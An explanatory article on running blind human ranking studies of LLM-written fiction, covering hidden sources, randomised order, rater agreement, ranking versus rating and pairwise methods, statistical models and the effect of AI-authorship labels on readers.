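# Blind ranking of LLM-generated stories by human readers: hidden sources, random order, independent raters and measures of agreement

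## What a blind ranking study is and where its rules come from

A blind ranking study compares how well different language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write fiction. Researchers give several models the same instruction, hide which model wrote which story, and ask people to rank the stories from best to worst. Psychologists worked out most of the rules for this method in the late 1970s and early 1980s, to measure the creativity of collages, poems and stories.

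### One study from start to finish

This example study is small enough to follow by hand, and its numbers are invented. The researchers write three prompts. A prompt is the instruction or premise from which every compared story is written. The first is about a locksmith called out to her own childhood home, the second about a night-bus driver whose last passenger will not get off, and the third about two sisters dividing an orchard. The researchers settle the wording before anyone generates a story, so that nobody can later drop a prompt on which a favourite did badly.

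Four systems take part. A system is whatever produced a story: a model, a model with a particular method, or a human author. Ash, Birch and Cedar are different models. Elm is Cedar with an added instruction to write an outline first, and it counts as a separate system because the researchers want to know whether the outline helps. Each system writes one story for each of three prompts, which makes twelve stories. The stories by different systems for one prompt form a story set, so there are three story sets.

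Someone who will have no contact with the readers now replaces the systems' names with random codes. Ash's locksmith story becomes 64 and Birch's becomes 27. The bus stories get new codes, so a reader who liked 27 cannot use the code to favor the same system again. The same person saves the key, which is the list linking codes to systems, in a file that nobody opens until all the rankings are in. That person also shuffles the order of the stories separately for each reader.

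A panel of three raters judges the stories. Each rater reads alone and sends back one ranking per story set. Then the researchers open the key and fill in a table. Each cell lists the ranks from raters 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and a rank of 1 is best.

| System | Locksmith | Night bus | Orchard | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 4 | 2.22 |
| Birch | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.67 |
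| Cedar | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 3.33 |
| Elm | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 2.78 |

Birch comes out ahead, and the outline seems to have helped Cedar, but the researchers also have to check whether the raters agree. Four stories make six pairs, so across three sets there are 18 pairs on which to compare any two raters. Raters 1 and 2 put 14 of the 18 in the same order. Raters 2 and 3 agreed on only 7, fewer than the average of 9 expected from random rankings. Most of the disagreement is over Elm, which rater 3 put first twice and the other two never placed above third. Elm's mean rank of 2.78 therefore doesn't reflect any rater's view of it, and the apparent benefit of the outline comes entirely from rater 3.

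Real protocols follow much the same steps. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) compares programs that write literature reviews, not stories, but it describes its procedure in unusual detail. Expert evaluators received manuscripts labelled A, B and C, and the key to the labels changed from topic to topic and was stored separately. The experts ranked manuscripts only within a topic and could declare a tie only if they saw no meaningful difference in overall quality. The researchers then split each ranking into wins, ties and losses between pairs. For each pair they used the verdict that at least two experts shared, and all 72 comparisons had one.

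*A Confederacy of Models* (2023) gave every story a random identifier and told raters that the set mixed human and machine writing, but not which stories were which. It sent them all the stories at once so that they could go back and revise their ratings, a sensible precaution because a rater has nothing to compare the first story with. Studies vary a good deal in scale. Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, had 58 readers rank four endings for each of 25 stories.

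### Preparing the story sets

Researchers can use a ranking to compare systems only if they hold everything else they can constant across the stories in a set. Every system therefore has to receive the same prompt, word for word. If one model receives "write a story" and another "write a moving story for a literary magazine", the raters are partly ranking the prompts.

A language model writes a different story each time it runs, so researchers must choose carefully which one the raters see. The safe course is to set a rule in advance, such as "the first complete story". Suppose that one system always writes stories worth 6 out of 10, while a more erratic system writes a story worth 8 three times in ten and a story worth 4 otherwise. With one output each, the erratic system wins 30% of the sets. If the researchers instead generate five stories per system and pick the best of each by hand,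 the erratic system has at least one 8 among its five with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, so it wins about 83% of the sets. The study then measures how good each system's best story is when a discerning reader picks it out, rather than which system writes the better story on request.

Researchers can reasonably have readers compare stories that a program selected, if they mean to test the program. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used two OpenAI models to produce 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their own scoring program to pick the best and the worst. Their 46 crowd workers preferred the story the program scored highest 56.4% of the time. The result helps evaluate the scoring program, as the researchers intended, but doesn't show which OpenAI model writes better.

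Stories need a common length limit because length and preference are correlated. For their main collection, Fein and colleagues paired stories from a Reddit forum where people write to shared prompts and vote on the results. In 65.25% of the pairs, the story with more votes was also the longer one. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced. A scoring program they trained without this step favoured the longer story in most cases. The longer stories may really have been better, but researchers can't tell from a ranking when one system writes 900 words and another 400. It therefore helps to ask for a narrow range, such as 450 to 550 words, and to decide beforehand what happens to a story outside it. The result then applies only to stories of about that length.

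### Why people do the ranking

Software can check a sum or a piece of code, but stories have no answer key because a single prompt can lead to many good ones. The obvious alternative to human raters is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. Fein and colleagues tried several on the Reddit pairs, and the best ready-made one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the readers' favourite 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

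Newer models have since replaced that one, but later work still finds large gaps. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM judge scored the same human and AI stories on eleven aspects of creativity without being told the source of each story. The people rated the two groups similarly; only authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, both in favour of the AI stories. The LLM judge gave every AI story full marks on several aspects, including originality and overall creativity, so those scores cannot be used to rank the different models that wrote the stories.

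*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports a smaller test, with 30 pairs of stories and one human reviewer per pair. The LLM judge and the reviewers agreed in 63.3% of pairs on how well a story followed its instructions, and less often on overall creative quality. Some of that disagreement may reflect personal taste, since only one reviewer read each pair. The LLM judge's verdicts on quality were fairly consistent, even though they often differed from the reviewers'. When the researchers swapped the order of the stories, its verdict stayed the same 83.3% of the time on quality, compared with 76.7% on instructions.

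A study that uses human readers must still decide what to ask them. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) argue against pursuing one general benchmark of narrative quality and for better measures of individual attributes. An overall ranking is open to that objection because it records which story readers preferred but not why.

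### The consensual assessment technique

*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) traces the use of informed opinion as a measurement back to Francis Galton, who used biographical dictionaries around 1870 to select outstanding writers and scientists. In the 1960s, researchers at Berkeley asked a dean and four colleagues to name the forty most creative architects in the United States. When researchers moved from judging people to judging products, most of them gave the raters a definition of creativity or trained them to agree, so the raters' agreement mainly showed that the training had worked.

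Teresa Amabile, a social psychologist, studied how circumstances affect creativity, for instance whether the promise of a reward dampens it. The tests of the day treated creativity as a lasting trait and brought out differences between individuals, which such experiments try to keep small. In 1982 Amabile set out the consensual assessment technique, which judges creativity by products instead. A product counts as creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", and appropriate observers are people familiar with that kind of work.

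The procedure follows from the definition. As Hennessey and colleagues describe it, raters (called judges in the creativity literature) need some experience of the domain, and roughly the same amount. How much they need depends on the task. Children and adults of all sorts have rated paper collages reliably, but a panel for physics would have to be far more select. The raters work separately, without training or set criteria, and don't confer. They rate the products relative to one another because nearly everything from an experiment would score at the bottom of the scale if compared with the greatest works in the field. Each rater sees the products in a different random order, since people who all read in the same order might agree for reasons unrelated to the work. When a task is new to the technique, raters also score technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that the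 researchers can check that the creativity ratings don't simply reflect how well made the products are or how much the raters liked them.

The instructions to raters can be very open. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, reprint a set from an earlier study of children's stories. Raters in that study did not have to defend their choices, and they were told, "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery".

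Hennessey and colleagues don't list hiding the maker's identity as a requirement, although raters were usually told only that undergraduates, or preschoolers, had made the work. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, explicitly state this requirement for prizes and admissions, and compare it to having musicians audition behind a screen. A contest between language models also needs an explicit rule, because raters may already have firm views about AI or particular companies.

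Story rankings adopt most of the remaining rules but usually ask which story is better, a broader question than which is more creative. They also share a limitation that Baer and McKool point out, which is that a moderately creative piece earns top marks in a dull group and low marks in a brilliant one. Birch's mean rank of 1.67 would be the same if all four systems wrote badly. Baer and McKool suggest mixing in a few works whose standing earlier raters have established, and a story study could do the same.

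### How well the raters agreed

Researchers usually report agreement under the technique as coefficient alpha, which approaches 1 as raters' scores rise and fall together and also increases with the number of raters. By convention, an alpha of .70 is high enough for researchers to average the ratings. Reliabilities ranged from .72 to .93 in Amabile's 21 studies of collages, poems and storytelling, and mostly from .70 to .90 in later work by other researchers. Panels averaged just over ten raters. Hennessey and colleagues also report high agreement in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea, where local teachers rated local children's collages and stories.

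The most useful figures for fiction come from Baer and colleagues, who in 2004 had 13 writers, editors, teachers and psychologists rate the work of American eighth-graders. Alpha was .940 for 103 stories, .957 for 103 personal narratives and .868 for 102 poems. Baer and colleagues attribute these high values to an unusually wide range of ability among the pupils, who came from every kind of school. Agreement on stories by language models may be lower, because four strong systems writing to one prompt may differ far less than a national sample of eighth-graders, and raters have a harder time agreeing on small differences.

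The pupils had also written to many different assignments, and the raters still agreed. That agreement doesn't justify giving systems different prompts in a contest, because raters can agree that one story is better even when the reason is a better prompt. Baer and colleagues note that a pupil given another assignment might have written something more or less creative.

There is some evidence that the scores measure creativity rather than general approval. In Amabile's work on collages, creativity ratings correlated .81 with novel use of materials, but only .13 with technical goodness and −.26 with neatness.

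### The charge of inconsistency

Cseh and Jeffries (2019) accept in *A Scattered CAT* that the technique often works, but they complain that researchers who claim to use it do very different things. One team had two raters judge 439 engineering designs, while another had 134 members of the public, split into four groups, judge two mobile-phone products. Rating scales range from three to ten points, often with no reason given. Some researchers break the original rules by training their raters or letting them talk beforehand, and many don't report whether they told raters to compare the products with one another. In one data set, each rater seems to have had 3,564 responses to judge, and it is hard to imagine anyone really comparing that many.

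Panel size is a particular problem because adding raters can raise alpha even when they agree no more closely. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study in which alpha was .94 when 106 college students rated a collection of poems, but only .53 when the panel was cut to ten.

Defenders of the technique have a decent answer to that last point, at least for expert panels. Because using 13 raters might inflate the reliability, Baer and colleagues also drew pairs of raters at random and correlated their scores directly. The average correlation was .76 for stories and .66 for poems, so the agreement wasn't just a result of the panel's size. On the wider criticism, defenders can say that a technique meant for collages, poems and engineering designs has to be adapted, and that reliabilities have stayed respectable across these varied uses. They can also say that prize committees work in much the same way, by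 asking people who know the field.

The variety argument is weaker than it looks, because respectable alphas in many differently run studies show only that the raters within each panel agreed with one another. Two panels with different instructions and scales might still put the same stories in a different order, and readers need to know whether they would before comparing two rankings of language models. Cseh and Jeffries call for experiments that deliberately vary the procedure. Until someone runs them for stories, a ranking is hard to compare with any other unless its report gives the number of raters and their experience, the exact instructions, the scale and the statistic.

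## Ranking, rating and pairwise choice

Researchers can ask raters for a ranking, a rating or a pairwise choice. In a ranking, the rater orders a set of stories from best to worst. In a rating, the rater scores each story on a scale, such as 1 to 5. In a pairwise choice, the rater reads two stories and picks the better one. The three methods can produce different winners from the same set of stories.

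Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) found this with a language model's answers to ordinary instructions. They made two improved versions of the model, one using a scoring program trained on ratings and the other using one trained on pairwise choices. When people judged the results by pairwise choice, the choice-trained version led the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained version led it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the choice-trained version led by 4 points and the rating-trained version by 5, so the order narrowly reversed.

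### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose five raters each rank stories A, B, C and D, which four systems wrote for the same prompt.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank sum | 9 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Mean rank | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

A ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between stories are or, as with Birch's mean rank, how good the stories are overall. Rater 1 may have loved A and B and found the other two dull, with private scores of 9, 8, 3 and 2 out of 10. A harsher reader with private scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same ranking. Averaging the ranks doesn't reveal the overall level, because four ranks always average 2.5. Passadakis, Song and Gatt (2025), in *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling*, had people rank seven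 stories that different programs had written from the same photographs. For overall appeal, the best program's mean position was 2.37 and the worst program's was 4.88, but the seven positions had to average 4 however good or bad the stories were.

A system can also win most comparisons with only a slightly higher average score. In *EvolvR* (2025), four professional screenwriters scored stories from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including coherence and surprise. The stories of a specially trained model beat those of the untrained one in 64% of comparisons, but the average scores were 3.59 and 3.46. A reader who saw only the win rate would probably imagine a larger improvement.

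Ranks also depend on which stories are in the set. For example, a fifth story, E, might be added to the table, with raters 1, 2 and 4 putting it last and raters 3 and 5 putting it between B and A. A then drops one place for raters 3 and 5, and its rank sum rises from 9 to 11, equal to B's. No rater has changed their mind about A and B, and three of the five still prefer A. A second story placed in the same way would put B in the lead.

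### What ratings and pairwise choices leave out

Ratings show how far apart stories are and how good they are overall, but only if raters use the scale in the same way, and they often don't. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list the usual problems: one person's 7 is another's 8, some people avoid the ends of the scale, and a rater may want a point between two of those on offer. Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers rate how positive or negative English words and short phrases were on a nine-point scale, then rate 180 of the terms again. In 37% of cases the second score differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average, and the inconsistency grew with the time between the two. People who rate stories on different days may be inconsistent in the same way.

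The cleanest comparison of rating and pairwise choice comes from a study of paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, five for each of three genres, judge 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert scored paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 to 1), was 0.795 for rankings based on pairwise choices and 0.697 for rankings based on scores. The difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception, which makes it relevant to fiction. However, the pairwise results had no fixed scale and couldn't be compared across genres. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to fix the scale, and the pairwise choices to set the order. A story study could do something similar with little extra work by asking raters to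 rank the set and then score each story.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) traces pairwise choice to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone and cites later work in which it made teachers' marking of pupils' writing more consistent. Pairwise choice suits a study that compares only two things. For *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), 18 trained annotators read 100 pairs of stories, one by a person and one by a language model, and said which was more creative. The human story won 88 times. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), experts made 500 choices between stories by a model trained with a new method and stories by a small baseline model. Any two experts agreed on the better story 76.8% to 84.8% of the time.

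Like a ranking, a simple choice between two stories does not record how much better the reader thought one was. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* uses a five-level preference scale, which captures some of this information. The study also collected scores from 1 to 5 on a separate sample, with three raters scoring the same 100 stories.

Bansal and colleagues also found that scores and choices for the same pair of answers disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Reversals account for only part of that figure, because a pair with equal scores but a clear preference also counts as a disagreement. The answers in mismatched pairs also tended to be close in quality. Still, researchers who ask for choices can't assume that scores would have put the systems in the same order.

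### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, the rater sees several items, usually four, and names only the best and the worst. If rater 1 names A as best and D as worst, A must beat B, C and D, and both B and C must beat D. That settles five of the six pairs and leaves only B against C open. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the usual score for an item:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

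In the five-rater table, A is best three times and worst once, so it scores (3 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4. B scores 0.2, C scores −0.2 and D scores −0.4. This order matches the order by mean rank, although the method does not use the middle of each ranking.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with rating scales by splitting each method's answers at random into two halves and checking how closely the two resulting rankings of the terms agreed. With equal numbers of answers, the correlation between halves was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed three answers per term to reach 0.95, while ratings needed ten.

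The saving doesn't apply to stories. Each best-worst answer covers four items, so three answers per term require twelve readings per term, compared with ten for the ratings. Two extra readings take little time when the items are words, but much more when they are stories. Once a rater has read four stories to name the best and the worst, a full ranking takes only one more decision, the order of the middle two.

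Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, used what amounts to best-worst scaling on fiction. They took 30 mystery stories from a website for amateur writers and cut each off just before the solution. Each story had four endings: the author's own, two by OpenAI's GPT-4o and one by Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model. GPT-4o wrote one ending from an instruction alone and the other with two examples added. Four undergraduates with experience in literary studies named the most and the least surprising ending of each story, giving 120 votes of each kind. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

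| Ending | Most surprising | Least surprising | Best-worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 58 | 15 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 34 | 8 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, instruction only | 24 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 | 87 | −0.69 |

Human endings received the most first-place votes, but the size of their lead depends on how it is measured. Bissell and colleagues report that readers were 2.94 times more likely to choose a human ending than a GPT-4o one, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The human endings took 48% of first-place votes and the two GPT-4o versions averaged 24% each, half as many. Together, the GPT-4o versions received 58 first-place votes, the same number as the human endings. Phi-3-mini received so many last-place votes that only 33 were left for the other three sources. With a stronger fourth system, the human endings might have looked more divisive, since they already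 drew more last-place votes than either GPT-4o version.

The undergraduates also scored every ending from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Each extra point for predictability multiplied an ending's odds of being voted the most surprising by 0.61, and each extra point for revealing an earlier event that caused the mystery multiplied them by 1.42. Ratings can therefore partly address the complaint that rankings don't show why readers preferred a story. Bissell and colleagues call the votes reader preferences, but the undergraduates were choosing the most surprising ending, and a reader can find an ending very surprising and still think it ruins the story.

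### The reading load

For stories, reading takes up most of a rater's time. A rater who ranks four stories can read each one once. If the researchers show all six pairs separately, each story appears in three pairs, which makes twelve readings. In general, *k* stories make *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs and *k*(*k* − 1) readings, so seven stories take 7 readings to rank and 42 to compare in separate pairs. A rater who remembers the stories will skim them the second time, but then the later choices are no longer fresh judgements.

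Each expert in the painting study compared 612 pairs drawn from 50 items. If the items were 500-word stories, a rater who read both stories for every comparison would read 612,000 words, while scoring each story once would require reading 25,000.

Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, compared ranking with pairwise choice in a simulation with 1,000 texts and artificial judges. Three rounds of ranking in groups of ten recovered the true order about as well as 24 rounds of pairwise choices (correlations of 0.93 and 0.92), with an eighth of the estimated effort. That estimate counts ranking ten texts as only five pairwise choices, and the simulation leaves out fatigue and forgetting, which are the main reasons to doubt that people could rank ten stories well.

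In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), six crowd workers each ranked 13 model outputs. Their rankings overlapped by 0.54 on average, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top places. The paper describes this as modest but reasonable given the difficulty of the task. Four or five stories per set seems a sensible limit, though no study here establishes it.

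### Ties and forced choice

Under forced choice, a rater who can't separate two stories still has to pick one. Researchers who allow ties need a rule for when to use them, or some raters will call a tie whenever the decision is hard. The guidelines printed in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) allow a tie when two pieces are of comparable quality, or when their strengths and weaknesses offset each other so that no winner can be justified. The first condition covers stories that may be hard to tell apart, such as two bland ones. The second covers stories that are hard to rank even though they clearly differ, such as a brilliant story with a broken ending and a tidy, dull one.

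In a ranking, tied stories normally share the average of the places they occupy. If rater 1 had tied B and C, each would receive a rank of 2.5. The rank sums would become 9, 11.5, 13.5 and 16, which still total 50.

Forced choice keeps the data simple and may pick up faint preferences that raters would otherwise not report, but it also adds noise. If every reader finds two stories equally good, the choices of a large panel will split roughly evenly, but a panel of five will always produce a winner. Raters may also break ties by some irrelevant habit, such as choosing the first story, which is one reason to vary the order.

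Discarding the hard cases does the most damage in a contest between systems, because it removes the cases in which the systems were closest and so exaggerates the differences between them. It can be reasonable for other purposes. For *StoryAlign* (2026), a collection of story preferences for training and testing scoring programs, annotators checked whether a human-written story was really better than three written by language models. The researchers dropped the 91 of 600 sets in which annotators were unsure, which is a reasonable way to get clean training data.

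### Turning rankings into a result

Mean rank is the simplest way to combine the five rankings, and it puts the stories in the order A, B, C, D. It counts every one-place difference equally. It also gives rater 5, who completely reversed rater 1's order, the same weight as the other raters. Without rater 5, the mean ranks would be 1.25, 2, 3 and 3.75, so the order would stay the same but the gap between A and D would widen from 1.4 places to 2.5.

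The Bradley-Terry model starts from pairs. It assigns each story a positive number, its worth, and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

P(A beats B) = a ÷ (a + b)

where a and b are the worths of the two stories. A computer then finds the worths that make the observed results most likely. The five rankings contain 30 pairwise results, of which A wins 11, B 9, C 6 and D 4. The best-fitting worths, scaled to add up to 1, are about 0.46, 0.29, 0.15 and 0.09. The model therefore estimates that a reader prefers A to B 61% of the time and A to D 83% of the time.

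The Plackett-Luce model extends this to whole rankings. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, describe a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best story, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is

P(A, B, C, D) = a ÷ (a + b + c + d) × b ÷ (b + c + d) × c ÷ (c + d)

The worths fitted to the table are about 0.45, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.07. Under these worths, rater 1's order has a probability of 18% and rater 5's about 0.5%, far below the 4.2% it would have under random ordering. Rater 5 may have unusual taste or may have numbered the stories backwards, so the researchers would want to check.

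When every rater ranks every story, Bradley-Terry always gives the same order as mean rank, because a story's rank sum determines its number of pairwise wins. The models are more useful when raters see different subsets. Mean rank overrates a story that was compared only with weak ones, while the models adjust for the strength of the stories it was compared with. They also give margins of error, but these will be too narrow if someone enters the six pairs from one ranking into Bradley-Terry as six separate judgements. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends both models to allow for ties.

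The models can fail with small panels. If only raters 1, 2 and 4 had taken part, every rater would have put A first, so the data would place no upper limit on A's worth and its estimate would be infinite. The software by Turner and colleagues avoids this by adding a few imaginary comparisons with an invented item, which pulls all the worths closer together.

Plackett-Luce also assumes that the odds of choosing one story over another don't depend on what else is available. This is doubtful when two systems write alike. If Bissell and colleagues had removed the GPT-4o endings written with examples, the model would redistribute the 34 first-place votes for those endings in proportion to the votes for the remaining endings, so most would go to the human endings. But readers who liked one GPT-4o ending may well have chosen the other GPT-4o ending next.

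### Fifty-eight readers and 25 stories

In the summer of 2024, Asano and Bastos ran one of the larger ranking studies of fiction. They recruited people who had studied Japanese literature or creative writing, or who worked in the field, and received 58 usable responses. Each of the 25 stories had a human-written opening and four endings. Version A was the author's original. ChatGPT-4 wrote version B from the opening alone and version C from a detailed prompt. For version D, a human author worked with ChatGPT-4, usually editing and rewriting its text. Readers saw the four endings in random order, without knowing how each was made, and ranked them from best to worst. The whole task took 60 to 150 minutes, and showing the endings in separate pairs could have tripled that time.

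The researchers gave 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, then added up each reader's points for each version. The mean totals over 25 stories were 145.0 for D, 139.6 for A, 134.6 for C and 130.7 for B. These totals exaggerate the differences. They correspond to mean ranks of 2.40, 2.47, 2.54 and 2.59, all close to the 2.5 that random ranking would give.

Asano and Bastos then fitted mixed models, which estimate the effect of each version while allowing for differences between readers and between stories. Only the top version, D, and the bottom version, B, clearly differed, with a moderate effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.56, or about half a standard deviation). The differences between D and A (0.20) and between D and C (0.39) were not significant. Asano and Bastos nonetheless conclude that readers reliably rated B below all the other versions, which is more than these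 comparisons support. They also describe D as the least original version, but they base this on discussions with seven of the readers, because readers ranked the versions only from best to worst.

The models also showed no systematic differences between readers' average scores, because the scoring rule makes such differences impossible. Each reader gives out 10 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 22 points per story and 550 over 25 stories, so every reader's average per version is exactly 137.5. The scores therefore can't show whether a reader is generous or harsh, and no story can score higher overall than another. The paper also reports a test in which the mean of 137.5 was significantly above the expected score, but the scoring rule always produces a mean of 137.5.

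Readers still differed over which version they preferred. The original human endings received some of the highest totals and some of the lowest, while D's totals were close together. Asano and Bastos regard this contrast as their most striking result, and a table of mean ranks would not have shown it.

### How many prompts a study needs

The versions did well on some stories and badly on others. Asano and Bastos report a variance of 0.061 between the four versions' means and a variance of 0.643 in a single version's mean from story to story, about ten times as large. On any one story, a version's average over 58 readers typically lay 0.8 points (the square root of 0.643) from its usual level, while the gap between D and A was only 0.22 points per story.

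These figures allow a rough calculation of how many stories such a study needs. Because the points for each story have a fixed total, a version can gain points only if others lose them, so the difference between two versions varies more than either version alone. If all four versions vary equally, the variance of the difference is 8/3 × 0.643, or about 1.71. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.31, and over 25 stories its standard error is 1.31 ÷ √25 = 0.26. A difference must be about twice its standard error to count as significant. The gap of 0.57 between D and B is just large enough, while a gap of 0.22 is far too small.

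An 80% chance of detecting a true gap *g* at the 5% significance level requires about 7.84 × 1.71 ÷ *g*² stories. That is about 41 stories for a gap as large as that between D and B, and nearly 290 for one as large as that between D and A.

Adding more readers would have a limited effect, because chance differences between individual readers account for only about 0.18 of the 0.643. Even with unlimited readers, the smaller gap would take about 200 stories to detect. Spreading the same effort over more prompts would help more. Asano and Bastos collected 58 × 25 = 1,450 rankings. If they had used 290 stories with five readers each, the standard error would have fallen from 0.26 to about 0.15.

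The number of prompts needed will differ for other systems and other kinds of prompt. If one system writes far better than the rest, 25 may be enough. But a study with three prompts and a hundred readers mostly measures how the systems did on those three prompts, more than how they would do on others, however precise the result.

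## Blinding: what is hidden from raters and whether it stays hidden

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a rater. Using more prompts and raters makes a result more precise, but that doesn't help if the raters are reacting to a name instead of a story. The obvious thing to hide is a story's source, but studies of language models need to hide several other things too, and researchers who call a study blind may have hidden only one of them.

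### What there is to hide

The broadest fact to hide from raters is whether a person or a machine wrote the story. This matters when a set includes human stories or raters suspect that it does.

Researchers also need to hide which model or method produced each story. A rater with no strong feelings about AI in general may still have a favourite chatbot. In the example with Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, a rater who knows that Elm used an outline may look for signs that the outline helped.

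Even when the sources are hidden, raters can learn the hypothesis from the instructions. If they are told that the study tests whether planning improves stories, they can favor whichever story looks most planned without knowing who wrote it. It is safer to tell them only that they will be comparing stories.

Finally, whoever analyses the data shouldn't have the key. In the example, the outline seemed to help only because of rater 3. Without that rater, Elm's mean rank worsens to 3.50 while Cedar's stays at 3.33, so the outline seems to do slight harm. A researcher could make a respectable case for either keeping or excluding rater 3, and one who hopes that outlines work will find the case for keeping more convincing. An easy remedy is for a colleague to replace the systems' names with P, Q, R and S in the data file, and for nobody to open the key until the analyst has decided on exclusions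 and statistics.

Hiding the raters' judgements from one another is a separate safeguard, which protects their independence.

### What raters know about the mix

Raters can be blind to the source of each story and still know that some of the stories come from machines, as in *A Confederacy of Models*. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams gave each of their ten raters 13 coded stories, one from each of 12 language models and one by a person. Before sending them out, the researchers deleted the remarks chatbots often put before a story, removed all titles and gave every text the same paragraph spacing.

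Some raters may have recognised stories they had written themselves. The writers and raters were all volunteers from honours and postgraduate creative writing courses. There were five writers and ten raters, but the acknowledgements thank only ten people for writing and grading. If that list is complete, some people did both, and random identifiers would not have hidden their own stories from them. Their batches would have had to exclude those stories.

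Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, hid more from one group of readers. These readers compared passages labeled only A and B, and neither the instructions nor the screen mentioned AI. They had no reason to look for AI-written text, whereas raters who know that the set includes both human and AI writing may spend part of the task trying to tell which is which.

There is some evidence that just knowing human and AI writing are mixed together affects readers' judgments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites earlier research in which people trusted AI-written content less when they believed it was mixed with human-written content. That research concerned trust, and none of these experiments compared story raters who knew of the mix with raters who didn't. A report should therefore at least quote exactly what the researchers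 told raters about the stories.

### How much a label changes

Researchers measure the effect of a label by keeping the text the same and changing only what readers believe about its author. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 such experiments with 27,491 people. In most of them, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT, and the researchers told some readers that AI had written it and others that a person had. The AI label lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

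In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes how the researchers tried to remove this effect. They varied the narrator's perspective, replaced human characters with aliens and robots, had people read about the abilities of AI beforehand, and gave the program a name and a gender, but none of this reliably helped. Readers were just as harsh when they believed that a person had used AI as a tool. If the endings in Asano and Bastos's study had been labeled, those that did best, which a human author wrote with ChatGPT-4, might well have lost their small lead.

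A single experiment can easily miss an effect of this size. The same three researchers had earlier reported, in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), that disclosure made a meaningful difference to evaluations of emotional poems but not of short stories. Raj and colleagues withdrew the paper in 2024.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, also found no reliable effect. They had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words, and gave each reader one of them with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author line. Average scores on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. The gap between the two names is about 4%, not far from the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found, so the results hardly conflict. Todasco and Cesare had only about 80 readers for each name and, given how widely the scores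 varied, would have needed nearly 800 for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

The names did change what readers imagined about the writing. Readers guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write when it was credited to a human, 6 when it was credited to Claude, and 75 when there was no author line. These are geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme guesses. Readers therefore form beliefs about the author even when a story is unlabelled. People who viewed AI unfavourably were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, while enthusiasts showed no such difference. Of the 300 people, 43 couldn't correctly say who had supposedly written the story they had just read, and Todasco and Cesare excluded them.

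Raj and colleagues always compared a text with itself, so their experiments don't show how good AI stories are. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied both who wrote the story and whom the label named as its author. Each participant read one story, and the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the published version had 1,682 adult participants and six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of who had written the story, so some labels were false.

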